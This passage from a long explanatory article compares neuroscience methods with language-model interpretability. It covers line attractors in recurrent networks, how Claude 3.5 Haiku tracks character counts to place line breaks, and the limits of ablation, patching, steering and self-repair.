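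Sussillo and Barak tested the method on a network of 1,000 units that had to store three bits. Each bit had its own input, which occasionally delivered a pulse of +1 or −1, and the network had to keep outputting the sign of the latest pulse on each. The search found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of the three bits, and most of the others were saddles between them. When they made one pulse gradually stronger, the network's state passed closer to a saddle and finally crossed to the new memory. Another network had to average the last two pulses it received, which requires storing two numbers. It had hardly any true fixed points, but its slow points formed a plane that could store both numbers. Sussillo and Barak cautioned that they had deliberately chosen simple tasks and that the method might not work on harder ones.

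### Motion and colour in prefrontal cortex

The best-known application to a brain came later the same year. In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) showed two monkeys a cloud of moving red and green dots. A cue told the monkey to judge either the main direction of motion or the main colour, so the same dots could call for different answers. The monkey answered by looking at one of two targets.

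A common explanation was that the brain filters out irrelevant information before it reaches prefrontal cortex. Mante and colleagues combined recordings of 388 single neurons and 1,014 small clusters of neurons, most of them from separate sessions. They used principal component analysis to reduce the population's activity to 12 dimensions, and regression to find the axes within that space that reflected choice, motion, colour and context. As the monkey watched the dots, the activity moved gradually along the choice axis. The motion and colour of the dots also pushed it away from this axis, in an arc that returned towards it by the time the dots disappeared.

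Irrelevant motion pushed the state along the motion direction almost as much as relevant motion did. Strong motion that the monkey was ignoring had a larger effect on the state than medium motion that it was judging, though only the medium motion had much influence on its choice. These results are hard to reconcile with early filtering of irrelevant motion. The directions for motion and choice also stayed nearly the same in both contexts, which was evidence against two other explanations.

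Mante and colleagues trained a recurrent network on a similar task and analysed its fixed points. The network accumulated evidence along an approximate line attractor, and a "selection vector" determined which evidence it accumulated. In the two-unit network, an input that raised $a$ by 1 and lowered $b$ by 1 would move the state, but the two changes cancel in the sum, so its effect would be gone a few steps later. The selection vector is the set of weights in that sum, here 1 and 1. In the trained network, the selection vector changed with the context, so the same motion signal accumulated when motion was relevant and faded when it wasn't.

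This explanation comes from the artificial network, and the recordings show only that it is possible. In one of the monkeys, the data on colour could not rule out early filtering. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, later fitted models directly to prefrontal responses and found that two mechanisms fit equally well. One changed the recurrent dynamics with context, while the other needed only subtle changes to the inputs. A single line also leaves out some of the activity. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, found an early phase of steady accumulation followed by a phase in which the activity rotates.

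### Sentiment classifiers

Sussillo was also among the researchers who applied fixed-point analysis to networks that process language, so the method came directly from neuroscience. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained four kinds of recurrent network to classify reviews as positive or negative. The networks read each review one token at a time and classified it at the end.

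In their main example, a network trained on Yelp reviews, the activity of individual units seemed hard to interpret, but two or three principal components captured about 90% of the variation in the network's state. The search found about 500 approximate fixed points along a curve that followed the direction the network used to classify reviews. Words such as "amazing" moved the state one way along the curve, words such as "horrible" moved it the other way, and neutral words had little effect.

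To see how long the network remembers a word, Maheswaranathan and colleagues converted each eigenvalue $\lambda$ into a time constant, the number of tokens over which a displacement shrinks to about 37% of its size:

$$\tau = \left|\frac{1}{\ln|\lambda|}\right|$$

An eigenvalue of 0.5 corresponds to a time constant of 1.4 tokens, and one of 0.999 to about 1,000 tokens. In the Yelp network, the slowest direction had a time constant of around 1,000 tokens and the next two around 100. The average review had about 175 words, so only a few directions could carry information from the start of a review to its end.

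So the networks mostly count positive and negative words, much as the two-unit network adds its inputs. The same mechanism appeared in nearly all the combinations of network and dataset, which is good evidence for universality on this task. But the task requires little more than counting. A model that ignores word order scored 93.4% on Yelp, compared with 95.1% for the network in the main example, and it beat all four recurrent designs on IMDB film reviews.

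Counting positive and negative words isn't enough to interpret phrases like "not bad". *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) examined this problem with an artificial task in which "extremely" strengthened the next word and "not" affected the next four. The trained network again had a line attractor, but it represented the effects of the two words along separate directions, where activity faded quickly. Researchers have extended the approach to more categories. With three categories, the attractors form a triangle instead of a line, and with *N* they form the equivalent shape in *N* − 1 dimensions, according to *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026).

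Comparing networks by their dynamics may also work better than similarity analysis. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, cites a study of recurrent networks in which the geometry of representations depended partly on details unrelated to what the networks did, while certain features of the dynamics gave more consistent results.

### Layers as time

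Fixed-point analysis fits transformers poorly. A recurrent network applies the same rule at every step and has to carry everything it remembers in its state. Each layer of a transformer has its own weights, so a state that one layer leaves unchanged may change in the next, and the calculation stops after the last layer whether or not the state has settled. Researchers can learn something about a network's memory from an eigenvalue of 0.999 if the same step repeats a thousand times, but they learn much less from it in a model with 32 different layers.

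Tokens are in one respect a more natural choice of time step, because the same weights process every token. But attention gives each token access to the activations of all earlier tokens, so the model's memory is a list that grows with the text rather than a single point in a space of fixed size.

Some researchers have treated depth as time anyway. In 2019 Yiping Lu and colleagues described tokens as particles moving through space from layer to layer. In *Transformer Dynamics* (2025), Fernando and Guitchounts acknowledged that transformers lack the inherent dynamics of recurrent networks, but they hoped to repeat the success of the dynamical approach in neuroscience. They recorded the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B twice in each of its 32 layers, at the last token of each of 1,000 texts. Each text gave them a path of 64 points through 4,096 dimensions.

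Each coordinate's value correlated with its value one step earlier at above 0.8, even in the earliest layers. Fernando and Guitchounts found this surprising, because no individual coordinate of the stream has a special role. But the stream is a running sum, so if each layer adds a modest amount to a large total, the totals before and after the layer will be similar in any set of coordinates.

They also plotted each coordinate's value against its rate of change and found that the typical coordinate went around about 11 times. When they shuffled the layers, the rotations disappeared. This is weak evidence of a periodic computation. Any value that rises and falls will go around in such a plot, because it moves right while rising and left while falling. Shuffling the layers destroys any gradual change, whether or not it is periodic.

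In their most interesting experiment, Fernando and Guitchounts reduced the paths to two principal components, moved the state to other points in that plane at different layers, and watched where it went. The state tended to head back towards its normal path after a move at layer 7, 15 or 23, but often ended up far away after a move at the first layer. A move at the last layer did even more damage. In a running sum, a displacement stays the same size unless later layers counteract it, so the recovery suggests that the middle layers compensate. However, the test used only one sentence, and it replaced the whole state with one rebuilt from two dimensions, which discards most of what the model had computed. Fernando and Guitchounts doubted that this showed how a model responds to subtler changes.

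The line attractor explained how the sentiment classifiers worked, but none of these findings explains how the model performs a particular task. Treating depth as time describes activity across layers, but it has not yet produced a mechanism that another method has confirmed. Work continues in two 2026 papers, *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* and *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, which both cite Fernando and Guitchounts. A third, *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models* (2026), draws on research into how brain activity differs between wakefulness and unconsciousness, and notes that researchers have rarely applied such analyses to language models.

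### How a language model counts characters

Researchers have learned more from the geometry of a transformer's activity when they started from a specific task. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line. In text with a fixed maximum width, such as an old email archive, a newline comes wherever the next word would not fit. The model receives tokens without their character counts, so it has to work out how long the current line is, how wide lines are in the document, and how long the next word will be. When the researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, the model was predicting newlines well by the third line.

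A linear probe accounted for 98.5% of the variation in the number of characters since the last newline (*R*² = 0.985), although the model doesn't store this count along a straight line, as the two-unit network does with the sum. Gurnee and colleagues found ten features in a sparse dictionary whose tuning curves together covered all the counts up to 150. One was active between about 35 and 55 characters, for example, and another between about 45 and 65. At most counts, two features were active at once, and those for higher counts covered wider ranges.

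The team then averaged the residual stream at each count from 1 to 150 and applied principal component analysis to the 150 averages. Six components explained 95% of the variance among the averages. In these six dimensions, the averages lay along a twisting curve, a one-dimensional manifold, and combinations of the ten features reproduced this curve closely. The 95% applies only to the averages. The model's count is noisier on individual tokens, and probes the team trained to read it were typically off by about five characters.

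A curve can represent the counts in few dimensions while keeping them distinguishable. Storing 150 counts in 150 separate dimensions would be wasteful, and putting them all on a straight line would either require very large activations or leave the points too close together to tell apart. A curve also makes it easier to compare two numbers. An attention head scores each earlier token by taking the dot product of a vector from the current token and a vector from that earlier token. If each number were a position on a straight line, the score would be the count times the line width, which gets larger as either number grows and has no peak where they match.

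Suppose instead that the model places each number on a circle, at 2° per character. The comparison then gives the cosine of the angle between the two numbers, which is highest when they are equal. If a head first rotates the counts by 16°, the result peaks when the line is eight characters short of its full width. The peak is broad, but a second circle that turns three times as fast, in two further dimensions, makes it narrower. For a line width of 80, the cosine on one circle and the average of the cosines on both are:

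| Characters so far | One circle | Two circles |
|---|---|---|
| 72 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 64 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 0.72 | 0.03 |
| 42 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| 12 | −0.50 | 0.25 |

The circles are a simplification, but Haiku does something similar. Newline tokens carry a representation of the width of the line they end. Heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads rotate the curve for the current count against the curve for line width, so that each count matches a slightly larger width. When the end of the line is near, the head attends to the previous newline. The model also has a counterpart to the small rise in the last row of the table, which Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. They show that it results naturally from packing many positions into few dimensions.

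A single boundary head isn't enough to tell how many characters are left on the line. One head, for example, responded similarly with 5 characters left and with 17. Other heads use different rotations, and together the heads distinguish all the distances that matter. Late in the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't.

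The character count also comes from several heads. Each of the important heads in the first layer makes a rough estimate from the number of tokens since the newline, at about four characters per token, and corrects it for unusually long or short tokens. Each head's output is close to a straight line, and the curve appears only when the outputs are added.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses the curve. They ablated the subspace containing it in one early layer, with random subspaces of the same size as a control, and the model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a newline. They also took a sentence that had reached 42 characters and replaced the average activity for 42 with the average for other counts, which changed whether the model broke the line. These results are much stronger evidence that the model uses the curve than the probe's accuracy is.

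Inserting the characters @@ into ordinary prose created an illusion that disrupted the model's newline prediction. Some of the counting heads also attend to @@, which marks positions in a common format for showing changes to code, so the inserted characters diverted their attention. Of the 180 two-character strings tested, most had only a moderate effect, and the few that seriously disrupted the prediction mostly came from code.

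Gurnee and colleagues had first tried to understand the task with probes and patching alone, but made little progress because they were looking for the wrong variables. The dictionary features showed them which quantities the model keeps separate. These features were fairly consistent across dictionaries of different sizes, with very similar tuning curves, although some split according to line width. The base64 features, by contrast, had multiplied as the dictionary grew. But listing the features made the mechanism look more complicated than it was, and the team found the simpler geometric description by hand. They had no general method for finding such curves, and acknowledged that finding them would be harder for concepts that aren't numbers.

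### Place cells and boundary cells

Gurnee and colleagues compare the ten features to place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular location. Different place cells fire at different points on a narrow track, so together they cover its length. The researchers also compare the features for characters remaining to boundary cells, which fire when an animal is at a certain distance from a wall.

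In both the model and the brain, many overlapping detectors cover a continuous quantity, each responding most strongly to a different value. The model's features also respond to wider ranges as the values grow, which resembles the way animals represent larger numbers less precisely. Gurnee and colleagues call the parallels suggestive but imperfect.

The comparison is weaker on two other points. First, a place cell is a physical cell that a neuroscientist can record, whereas the count features are directions that a sparse dictionary found. Second, such a dictionary would probably divide any smooth curve into overlapping pieces. The consistent tuning curves suggest that the pieces aren't arbitrary, but they don't show that the model itself is built from ten detectors. The evidence for the curve and the boundary heads is stronger, because the researchers could find them in the averages and the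 weights.

The mechanisms may also be quite different. Neuroscientists generally think an animal updates its sense of position recurrently as it moves, partly from its own movements, much as input accumulates along a line attractor. Haiku estimates the count afresh at each token by attending to the last newline. An animal can also see or touch a wall, whereas the edge of the text exists only as a pattern in the earlier lines.

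The analogy with place cells was drawn after the fact. Gurnee and colleagues found the count features while tracing the model's computation on a single sentence, and nothing in their account suggests that place cells led them to look for such features. Researchers could still use the analogy to design experiments. For instance, place cells often change their preferred locations when an animal enters a different environment, so researchers could test whether the count features change similarly between prose and code.

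### Replications in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated part of the study on five families of open models. Most of them had a smooth curve ordered by character count, as well as features that peaked at particular counts. GPT-2 was the exception, and even its largest version predicted newlines correctly only 19.7% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the much smaller Pythia-410m. T-Tech concluded that training data probably matters more than model size.

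Haiku's count was already accurate after its first layers, but in the seven open models that T-Tech probed, the best layer ranged from layer 3 to layer 18. Three principal components captured 94–98% of the variance among the averages in every model except GPT-2, so the signal looked simpler than Haiku's.

The simpler curves may be partly due to the design of the test. T-Tech wrapped every document at 150 characters, while Gurnee and colleagues varied the width. With a single width, the number of characters remaining is always about 150 minus the number so far, so neither a probe nor a tuning curve can distinguish the two counts. In the three strongest models for which T-Tech fitted a rotation, the curve completed a full turn in about 155 steps. This is close to the line width and could reflect either the models or the data. T-Tech also made no interventions and describes its probe results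 as correlational. The replication confirms that such curves are common in language models, but it does not show that other models use them as Haiku does.

Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, asked whether the same geometry appears for other ordered quantities. They studied bracket depth, indentation in Python code, rows and columns in tables, and the size of numbers in text, using two Gemma models and one Qwen model. Column number and bracket depth each seemed to form a one-dimensional curve, while indentation needed two or three dimensions. The size of numbers, measured in powers of ten, took four or five dimensions with no clear order, and its features had erratic tuning curves.

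The effect also depended on the model. Bassi and Tomar measured how much each attention head rearranged the distances between the averages. For indentation, the largest score was 0.80 in Qwen3-4B and 0.21 and 0.33 in the Gemma models, though probes worked about equally well in all three. The Qwen heads kept indentation levels in order, as Haiku's boundary heads do with character counts, but scrambled the order of number sizes. A strong rotation therefore doesn't by itself show that a head is comparing quantities.

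The result for brackets is less convincing than it looks. In Bassi and Tomar's similarity measurements for one of the Gemma models, the average for depth 0 differs clearly from the others, while those for depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical. A single component can explain most of the variance in such data just by separating "no brackets open" from "some brackets open", which is a much simpler distinction than a count. Bassi and Tomar attribute the tidy result to the model's ability to read the depth from the token itself, but the same closing bracket can occur at any depth.

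### Good fits that fail on new data

A low-dimensional summary can fit the data it came from very well and still be wrong. Bassi and Tomar's probes for bracket depth were at least 99% accurate on their training examples, but only 53–57% accurate on new ones. Guessing would give 9%, so the activations carry some information about depth. But the probes had mostly learned accidental associations between particular tokens and particular depths, which is easy to do with 4,000 training examples and activation vectors thousands of numbers long.

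The gap between training and test performance was even larger for the size of numbers. In one layer of Gemma-2-9B, a probe had an *R*² of 0.99 on its training data and −2.92 on new data. A negative *R*² means that the predictions were worse than always predicting the average. Someone who saw only the training score would conclude that the model represents the size of numbers almost perfectly.

Summaries of averages can similarly mislead, because averaging removes the variation between individual cases. In Haiku, a flat boundary separated the average activity for words that fit from the average for words that don't. When Gurnee and colleagues applied the boundary to real text, its AUROC was 0.91, which is good but well short of the 1.0 for perfect separation. Some of the errors came from the model's incorrect predictions of the next word.

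A summary can also be accurate for one step but fail over many. Maheswaranathan and colleagues' linear approximation predicted the next state of their sentiment network with an error of about 10%. When they ran it through whole reviews, the errors accumulated, and it classified the reviews much less accurately than the original network. A linear model trained directly on the reviews came within about 3% of the network's accuracy, so the approximation didn't fail because the task needed a nonlinear model.

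## Lesions, ablation and stimulation

To find out whether a behaviour depends on the activity that tuning curves and probes pick up, a researcher has to change that activity. Neurologists began by studying people with brain damage from a stroke or an injury, and neuroscientists later learned to destroy, silence and stimulate chosen brain areas in animals. Interpretability researchers have a counterpart for each of these techniques.

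### What a lesion can show

A lesion is damage to part of a brain. If animals perform a task worse after losing an area, but not after equally large lesions elsewhere, the intact brain must have depended on that area for the task in some way. The dependence may be specific to the task or very general.

Suppose people with damage to area A score 40% on a grammar test and 90% on a test of word meanings, while healthy people score 95% on both. Area A may be especially important for grammar, or the grammar test may be more demanding, so that damage almost anywhere would lower scores on it first. If a second group of patients, with damage to area B, scores 90% on grammar and 40% on word meanings, the difficulty of the tests can't explain both results. Neuroscientists call this pattern a double dissociation.

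The classic example is aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. People with Broca's aphasia speak with effort and little grammar but understand language relatively well. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but often make little sense. Their damage is usually in a different part of the cortex.

A double dissociation is good evidence that two abilities depend on partly separate parts of the brain, but it doesn't show what either part does. One part could store rules of grammar, hold the beginning of a sentence in memory, or supply a steady input that another part needs to function. The test scores could be the same in each case. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording encountered this problem in 2017 when they lesioned a simulated microprocessor. Hu and colleagues describe this as the difference between causal relevance and causal role.

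Stimulation has a similar limit. Stimulating either the frontal eye field, in the cortex, or the superior colliculus, in the midbrain, makes an animal's eyes jump. *Methods matter*, a primer on ways of interfering with the brain, points out that either area might therefore take part in voluntary eye movements, but the result doesn't show that either one normally does.

### Ablation, patching and steering

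To ablate part of a network, a researcher replaces its output with something else and lets the rest of the calculation run. Take an imaginary attention head that writes a number along one direction of the residual stream: 6 if the subject of the sentence is plural, and 4 if it is singular. Both are equally common, and the current sentence has a plural subject. There are three usual replacements:

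| Method | Replacement | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | 0 |
| Mean ablation | The head's average output over many inputs | 5 |
| Resample ablation | The head's output on another input, chosen at random | 4 or 6 |

Zero ablation removes the information about singular and plural, but it also removes a constant 5 that later layers may rely on, so it can do damage unrelated to grammar. Mean ablation keeps the constant but gives later layers a value that the head never produces. Resampling always gives a realistic value, but half the time that value is 6 and nothing changes, so researchers have to average over many samples. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats each replacement as a dose that can push a component's activity outside its normal range.

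In activation patching, the researcher replaces an activation with one from a run on a prompt that differs in one chosen way. In the earlier prompt about Mary and Tom, the correct next word is "Mary" because Tom gives the book. A second version has Mary give the book, which makes the correct word "Tom". The researcher runs the model on the first prompt and stores its activations. While running the model on the second prompt, the researcher overwrites one head's output with the stored one, and the later layers compute using the replaced output.

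A language model gives every candidate for the next token a score, called a logit, before it converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "Tom" is 3 on the first prompt and −3 on the second, and patching one head raises it from −3 to 1. That head has restored 4 of the 6 points that separate the prompts. Repeating this for every head and position shows which ones carry the difference between the prompts. However, Hu and colleagues cite work by Zhang and Nanda in which the results varied with how the researchers altered the prompt and which measure they used.

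Steering is the counterpart of stimulation. The researcher picks a direction $d$ in activation space and adds a multiple of it to the model's activations:

$$x' = x + \alpha d$$

The best-known example is Golden Gate Claude, where amplifying one feature was enough to make the model keep talking about the bridge. But as with the eye movements, this doesn't show how much the model relies on the feature in an ordinary conversation about San Francisco. A large $\alpha$ can also push the activations far outside their normal range. Removing the feature and checking whether the model can still discuss the bridge would better test what the feature normally does.

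### Two components that do the same job

Ablating components one at a time can miss the ones that matter most. Suppose a network replies in French if the combined output of two components, A and B, is at least 1. In one version of the network, both components output 1 whenever the text is French. In another, A does the same, but B is a backup that outputs 1 only if the text is French and A outputs 0. In both versions, the network still replies in French if either component is ablated alone, but not if both are.

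| Components removed | Reply when both are always active | Reply when B is a backup |
|---|---|---|
| None | French | French |
| A | French | French |
| B | French | French |
| A and B | Not French | Not French |

Someone who removed one component at a time would conclude that neither matters. Removing both would correct that mistake but wouldn't distinguish the two versions, which have the same results in every row of the table. To tell them apart, the researcher would have to record B while A is intact.

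Patching would also help distinguish the two versions. Both components are inactive on English text. If the researcher copies in A's activity from a French text, the network replies in French in both versions. Copying in B's activity has this effect only in the version where both components are active on French text. In the other version, B is a backup that was inactive on the French text, so there is no activity to copy.

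Brains have redundancy like this. According to *Methods matter*, permanently losing either the frontal eye field or the superior colliculus causes an animal only temporary difficulty with rapid eye movements, but losing both causes a lasting deficit.

### Self-repair in language models

Kevin Wang and colleagues found backup components in GPT-2 small while studying the task with Mary and Tom. When they ablated the heads that copy the right name to the output, other heads did some of the copying instead.

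McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found much the same in a larger model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is how much its own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. Its total effect is how far that logit falls when researchers ablate the layer and let the later layers respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it ought to be at least as large because ablating a layer also removes some of the later layers' input.

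In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made layer 20 contribute much more. This response was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. The Chinchilla model showed this effect despite being trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout causes such backups.

Part of this effect came from some late layers that normally push the top answer's logit down and pushed less after the ablation, rather than from one component taking over from another. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) identified an even more passive cause. They ablated single heads in several models and defined self-repair as the change in the right token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and the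 logit falls by only 0.2 without it, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Just before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head often shortens the stream, so the factor falls to $S'$ and everything that remains becomes larger. If DE is the head's direct effect and nothing else in the model responds, the change is

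$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

If a logit is 10, a head contributed 0.5 to it, and the ratio $S/S'$ is only 1.02, ablating the head changes the logit by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, even though no other component's output has changed. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this rescaling might account for 30% of the self-repair they measured.

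The effect also depends on the type of ablation. On the tokens where one head contributed most, the factor fell 91% of the time with resampling and every time with zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head sometimes raised the right token's logit, even though that head had been helping. The amount of self-repair varied so much between tokens that no simple correction, such as adding back 70%, would work.

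### Silencing and destroying a song area

Experiments on zebra finches had already shown that disabling one part of a system can cause a misleading response in the rest. The timing of an adult finch's song is thought to come from an area called HVC, which receives input from a smaller area called Nif. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, silenced Nif in five birds with muscimol, a drug that inhibits neurons. The birds typically sang within 20 minutes, but their songs had degenerated into something like the babble of young finches. The team also destroyed Nif permanently in five birds. When these birds started singing again two days later, their songs were close to normal. They couldn't have relearned their songs by practice, because they hadn't sung in between.

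To find out what happened during the gap, the team destroyed Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC. In the four birds with large enough lesions, HVC's resting activity dropped sharply and recovered over several hours. Some of the first songs after the lesion were badly degraded, but by the second day the birds sang normally and HVC's activity during the song had largely recovered. Otchy and colleagues concluded that HVC can produce the song without Nif but needs time to adjust to the lost input. In their simulation of HVC, making the neurons easier to excite was enough for recovery, though they couldn't rule out other mechanisms in the birds.

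Otchy and colleagues saw the same discrepancy in rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. A small injection of muscimol into motor cortex severely impaired one rat's performance. The team later destroyed motor cortex in the same rat, and ten days afterwards the rat performed as well as before. They call an area permissive if a behaviour needs its activity in the short term but gets no essential information from it, and instructive if it does supply such information. Silencing an area doesn't show which kind it is.

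Hu and colleagues compare the finch result to self-repair in language models, because in both cases the measured effect combines what a part did with how the rest of the system responded. However, silencing Nif made it look more important for song than it is, while self-repair makes an attention head look less important than it is.

A language model's later layers also respond faster than HVC, which took hours or days to adjust. They respond within a single forward pass, with no change to their weights. Ablating a component and then training the model further would be closer to the birds' recovery. Without that training, every ablation in a network is like the muscimol injection, because removing the component can disturb later layers that never needed its information, as in the example of the constant 5. Ablation can therefore overestimate a component's importance as well as underestimate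 it.

### An experiment that separates the explanations

Li, Daie and colleagues (2016), in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, dealt with redundancy by combining several interventions. Mice had to wait before making a movement, and during the wait neurons in the premotor cortex of both hemispheres carried activity that predicted which movement was coming. Each hemisphere might maintain this activity alone, each might need the other, or each might be able to maintain it and also restore it in the other. Some other area might also hold the plan and pass it to both. In their simplest forms, these explanations predict different results:

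| Explanation | One side silenced briefly | Both sides silenced briefly | Connection between the sides cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each side works alone | Activity stays lost on that side | Stays lost | Both sides keep it |
| Each side needs the other | Lost on both sides | Stays lost | Lost on both sides |
| Another area holds the plan | Returns | Returns | Both sides keep it |
| Each side can hold the plan and restore the other | Returns | Stays lost | Both sides keep it |
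| **Result** | Returned quickly | Did not return | Both sides could keep it |

Only the fourth explanation fits all three results, and no single column would have been enough to choose it. Recording the activity as it recovered also helped Li and colleagues, who would have learned much less from the mouse's eventual choice alone.

Interpretability researchers have begun to use a similar approach. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a method that removes the main circuit for a task and then looks for components that matter only when that circuit is missing. In the French example, that means removing A and then testing B. The method recovered backups that earlier work had documented, and the paper argues that an explanation of a self-repairing model should include how other components take over after damage.

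### Localizing "language units"

Researchers have to choose a target before they lesion anything. Neuroscientists often do this with a functional localizer, which compares responses to two sets of stimuli that differ mainly in whether they engage the function of interest. For example, areas that respond more to faces than to objects are candidates for processing faces. In a review of neuroscience methods that interpretability could adopt, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) note that this evidence is only correlational.

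In 2024 Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues used a localizer to pick out units in language models, and argued that these units formed a "language network". *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) argues that outlier units could explain the results instead. Some units in language models have extreme activations, and setting them to zero can badly damage a model whatever they represent. A localizer that happened to select these units would seem to have found something essential to language.

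Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) later found further reasons to doubt localizers in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*. In 11 language models and 5 models that also process images, they looked for units for mathematics and for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe and want. They then compared lesions of the selected units with lesions of random and low-activation units. Lesioning the low-activation units sometimes impaired performance more than lesioning the selected ones, and lesioning the mathematics units often impaired theory of mind more than lesioning the theory-of-mind units did.

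*On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) reports a more favourable result from 20 language models. It compares lesions of theory-of-mind units with lesions of the least active units, and concludes that theory of mind and the understanding of implied meaning share causally relevant units "to a non-trivial degree". This could be true even if the models have no dedicated module for theory of mind. The least active units may also differ from the theory-of-mind units in many ways besides their function, so a comparison with equally active units would be more convincing.

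*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) looked for a double dissociation between Chinese and English in 17 models. The study ablated the units that seemed most important for one language and measured how much worse the model predicted 44 sentences in each language. Removing the Chinese units hurt Chinese significantly more than English in every model. The opposite effect, from removing the English units, was much less reliable, and only five models showed the full double dissociation.

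A weaker statistical test, for an interaction, was positive in all 17. It is weaker because it can be positive even when both lesions hurt the same language more. Suppose removing the Chinese units raises the error by 0.9 on Chinese and 0.1 on English, while removing the English units raises it by 0.4 on Chinese and 0.3 on English. The targeted language is hurt more by 0.8 in the first case and less by 0.1 in the second, so the sum is still positive, at 0.7. The results also changed with the method used to decide which units were important. Most models do seem to have some language-specific units, but the evidence for clearly separate Chinese and English modules is poor.

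Other researchers lesion models to find which parts make them resemble a brain. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) lesioned six models and measured how well their activity still predicted human brain recordings. Removing parameters shared by all the languages reduced the match most, mainly in the brain's language areas. Removing parameters specific to one language had a smaller effect, mostly on predictions for people who heard that language. The English and French lesions each affected predictions for the other language's speakers more than for Chinese speakers.

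### Language models with aphasia

Researchers were lesioning neural networks to imitate patients with brain damage long before mechanistic interpretability existed. In 1991, Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice damaged a small network to study dyslexia caused by brain injury. In January 2026, Wang, Zheng and colleagues took a similar approach with modern language models in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*.

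They used two related models, OLMo and OLMoE. OLMo has ordinary layers, while each of OLMoE's 16 layers contains 64 groups of units, called experts, and uses eight of them for each token. The team trained copies of the models on either 313 speech samples from people with Broca's aphasia or 63 from people with Wernicke's. They ranked the components by their contribution to this training, then damaged the top 0.5% to 2%. In OLMoE, 2% is about 20 experts. Their main lesion overwrote a component's weights with random values.

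The team measured the damage using the parts of the Western Aphasia Battery, a standard clinical test, that work as text. Its overall score runs from 0 to 100, and clinicians treat a score above 93.8 as normal. The intact models scored between 93.97 and 94.82. Larger lesions lowered the score further, and targeted lesions did more harm than random lesions of the same size. In OLMo, the effects of the Broca and Wernicke lesions became more similar as the lesions grew, while in OLMoE the Wernicke lesions lowered the score faster.

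The random lesions are a useful control, but they don't rule out a simpler explanation. The components that contribute most to training on aphasic speech may also contribute most to training on any speech, in which case damaging them would harm almost every ability. A better control would have been to damage the components that contribute most to training on healthy speech. The cutoff for aphasia is also less meaningful than it sounds, because the intact models scored at most about one point above it.

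The overall score measures the severity of a deficit more than its type, so it can't establish a double dissociation. The evidence about type comes mostly from answers to one question, "How are you today?" OLMoE with a Broca lesion answered only "Yes", and OLMo with a Wernicke lesion replied, "You are not an AI model." The answers resemble the two kinds of aphasia, but one question is not enough evidence. Scores for grammar and meaning after each kind of lesion would be much more informative.

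### Editing, exhaustive search and redundant features

Finding where a model stores a fact is a poor guide to where to edit it. *Trading places*, an essay in The Transmitter on what neuroscience and machine learning have taken from each other, notes that researchers can change a model's output in specific ways by altering weights outside the part that localization identified. It also warns of localization illusions, in which an intervention wrongly links part of the network to a function.

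An edit to one layer can override a fact supplied by another, because both layers add to the residual stream. Suppose layer 5 supplies the fact that Honus Wagner played baseball. Someone could make the model answer "tennis" by changing layer 12 to add a strong signal for tennis whenever the text mentions Wagner. The edit would work even though the fact normally comes from layer 5. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence of where the model stored the fact, and someone who wants to edit a model should test the edits directly.

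Claims that a few units control a behaviour need similar care. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, re-examined a report that some units detect and influence a model's tendency to make things up. A probe selected 22 such units across three sets of questions, but 19 of them correlated above 0.7 with at least one unselected unit, so the selection was partly arbitrary. Suppressing nine of the units lowered the model's accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%. Suppressing random units from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so more than half of the drop was not specific to the selected units, although Cavus and colleagues describe the effect as beyond the random baseline.

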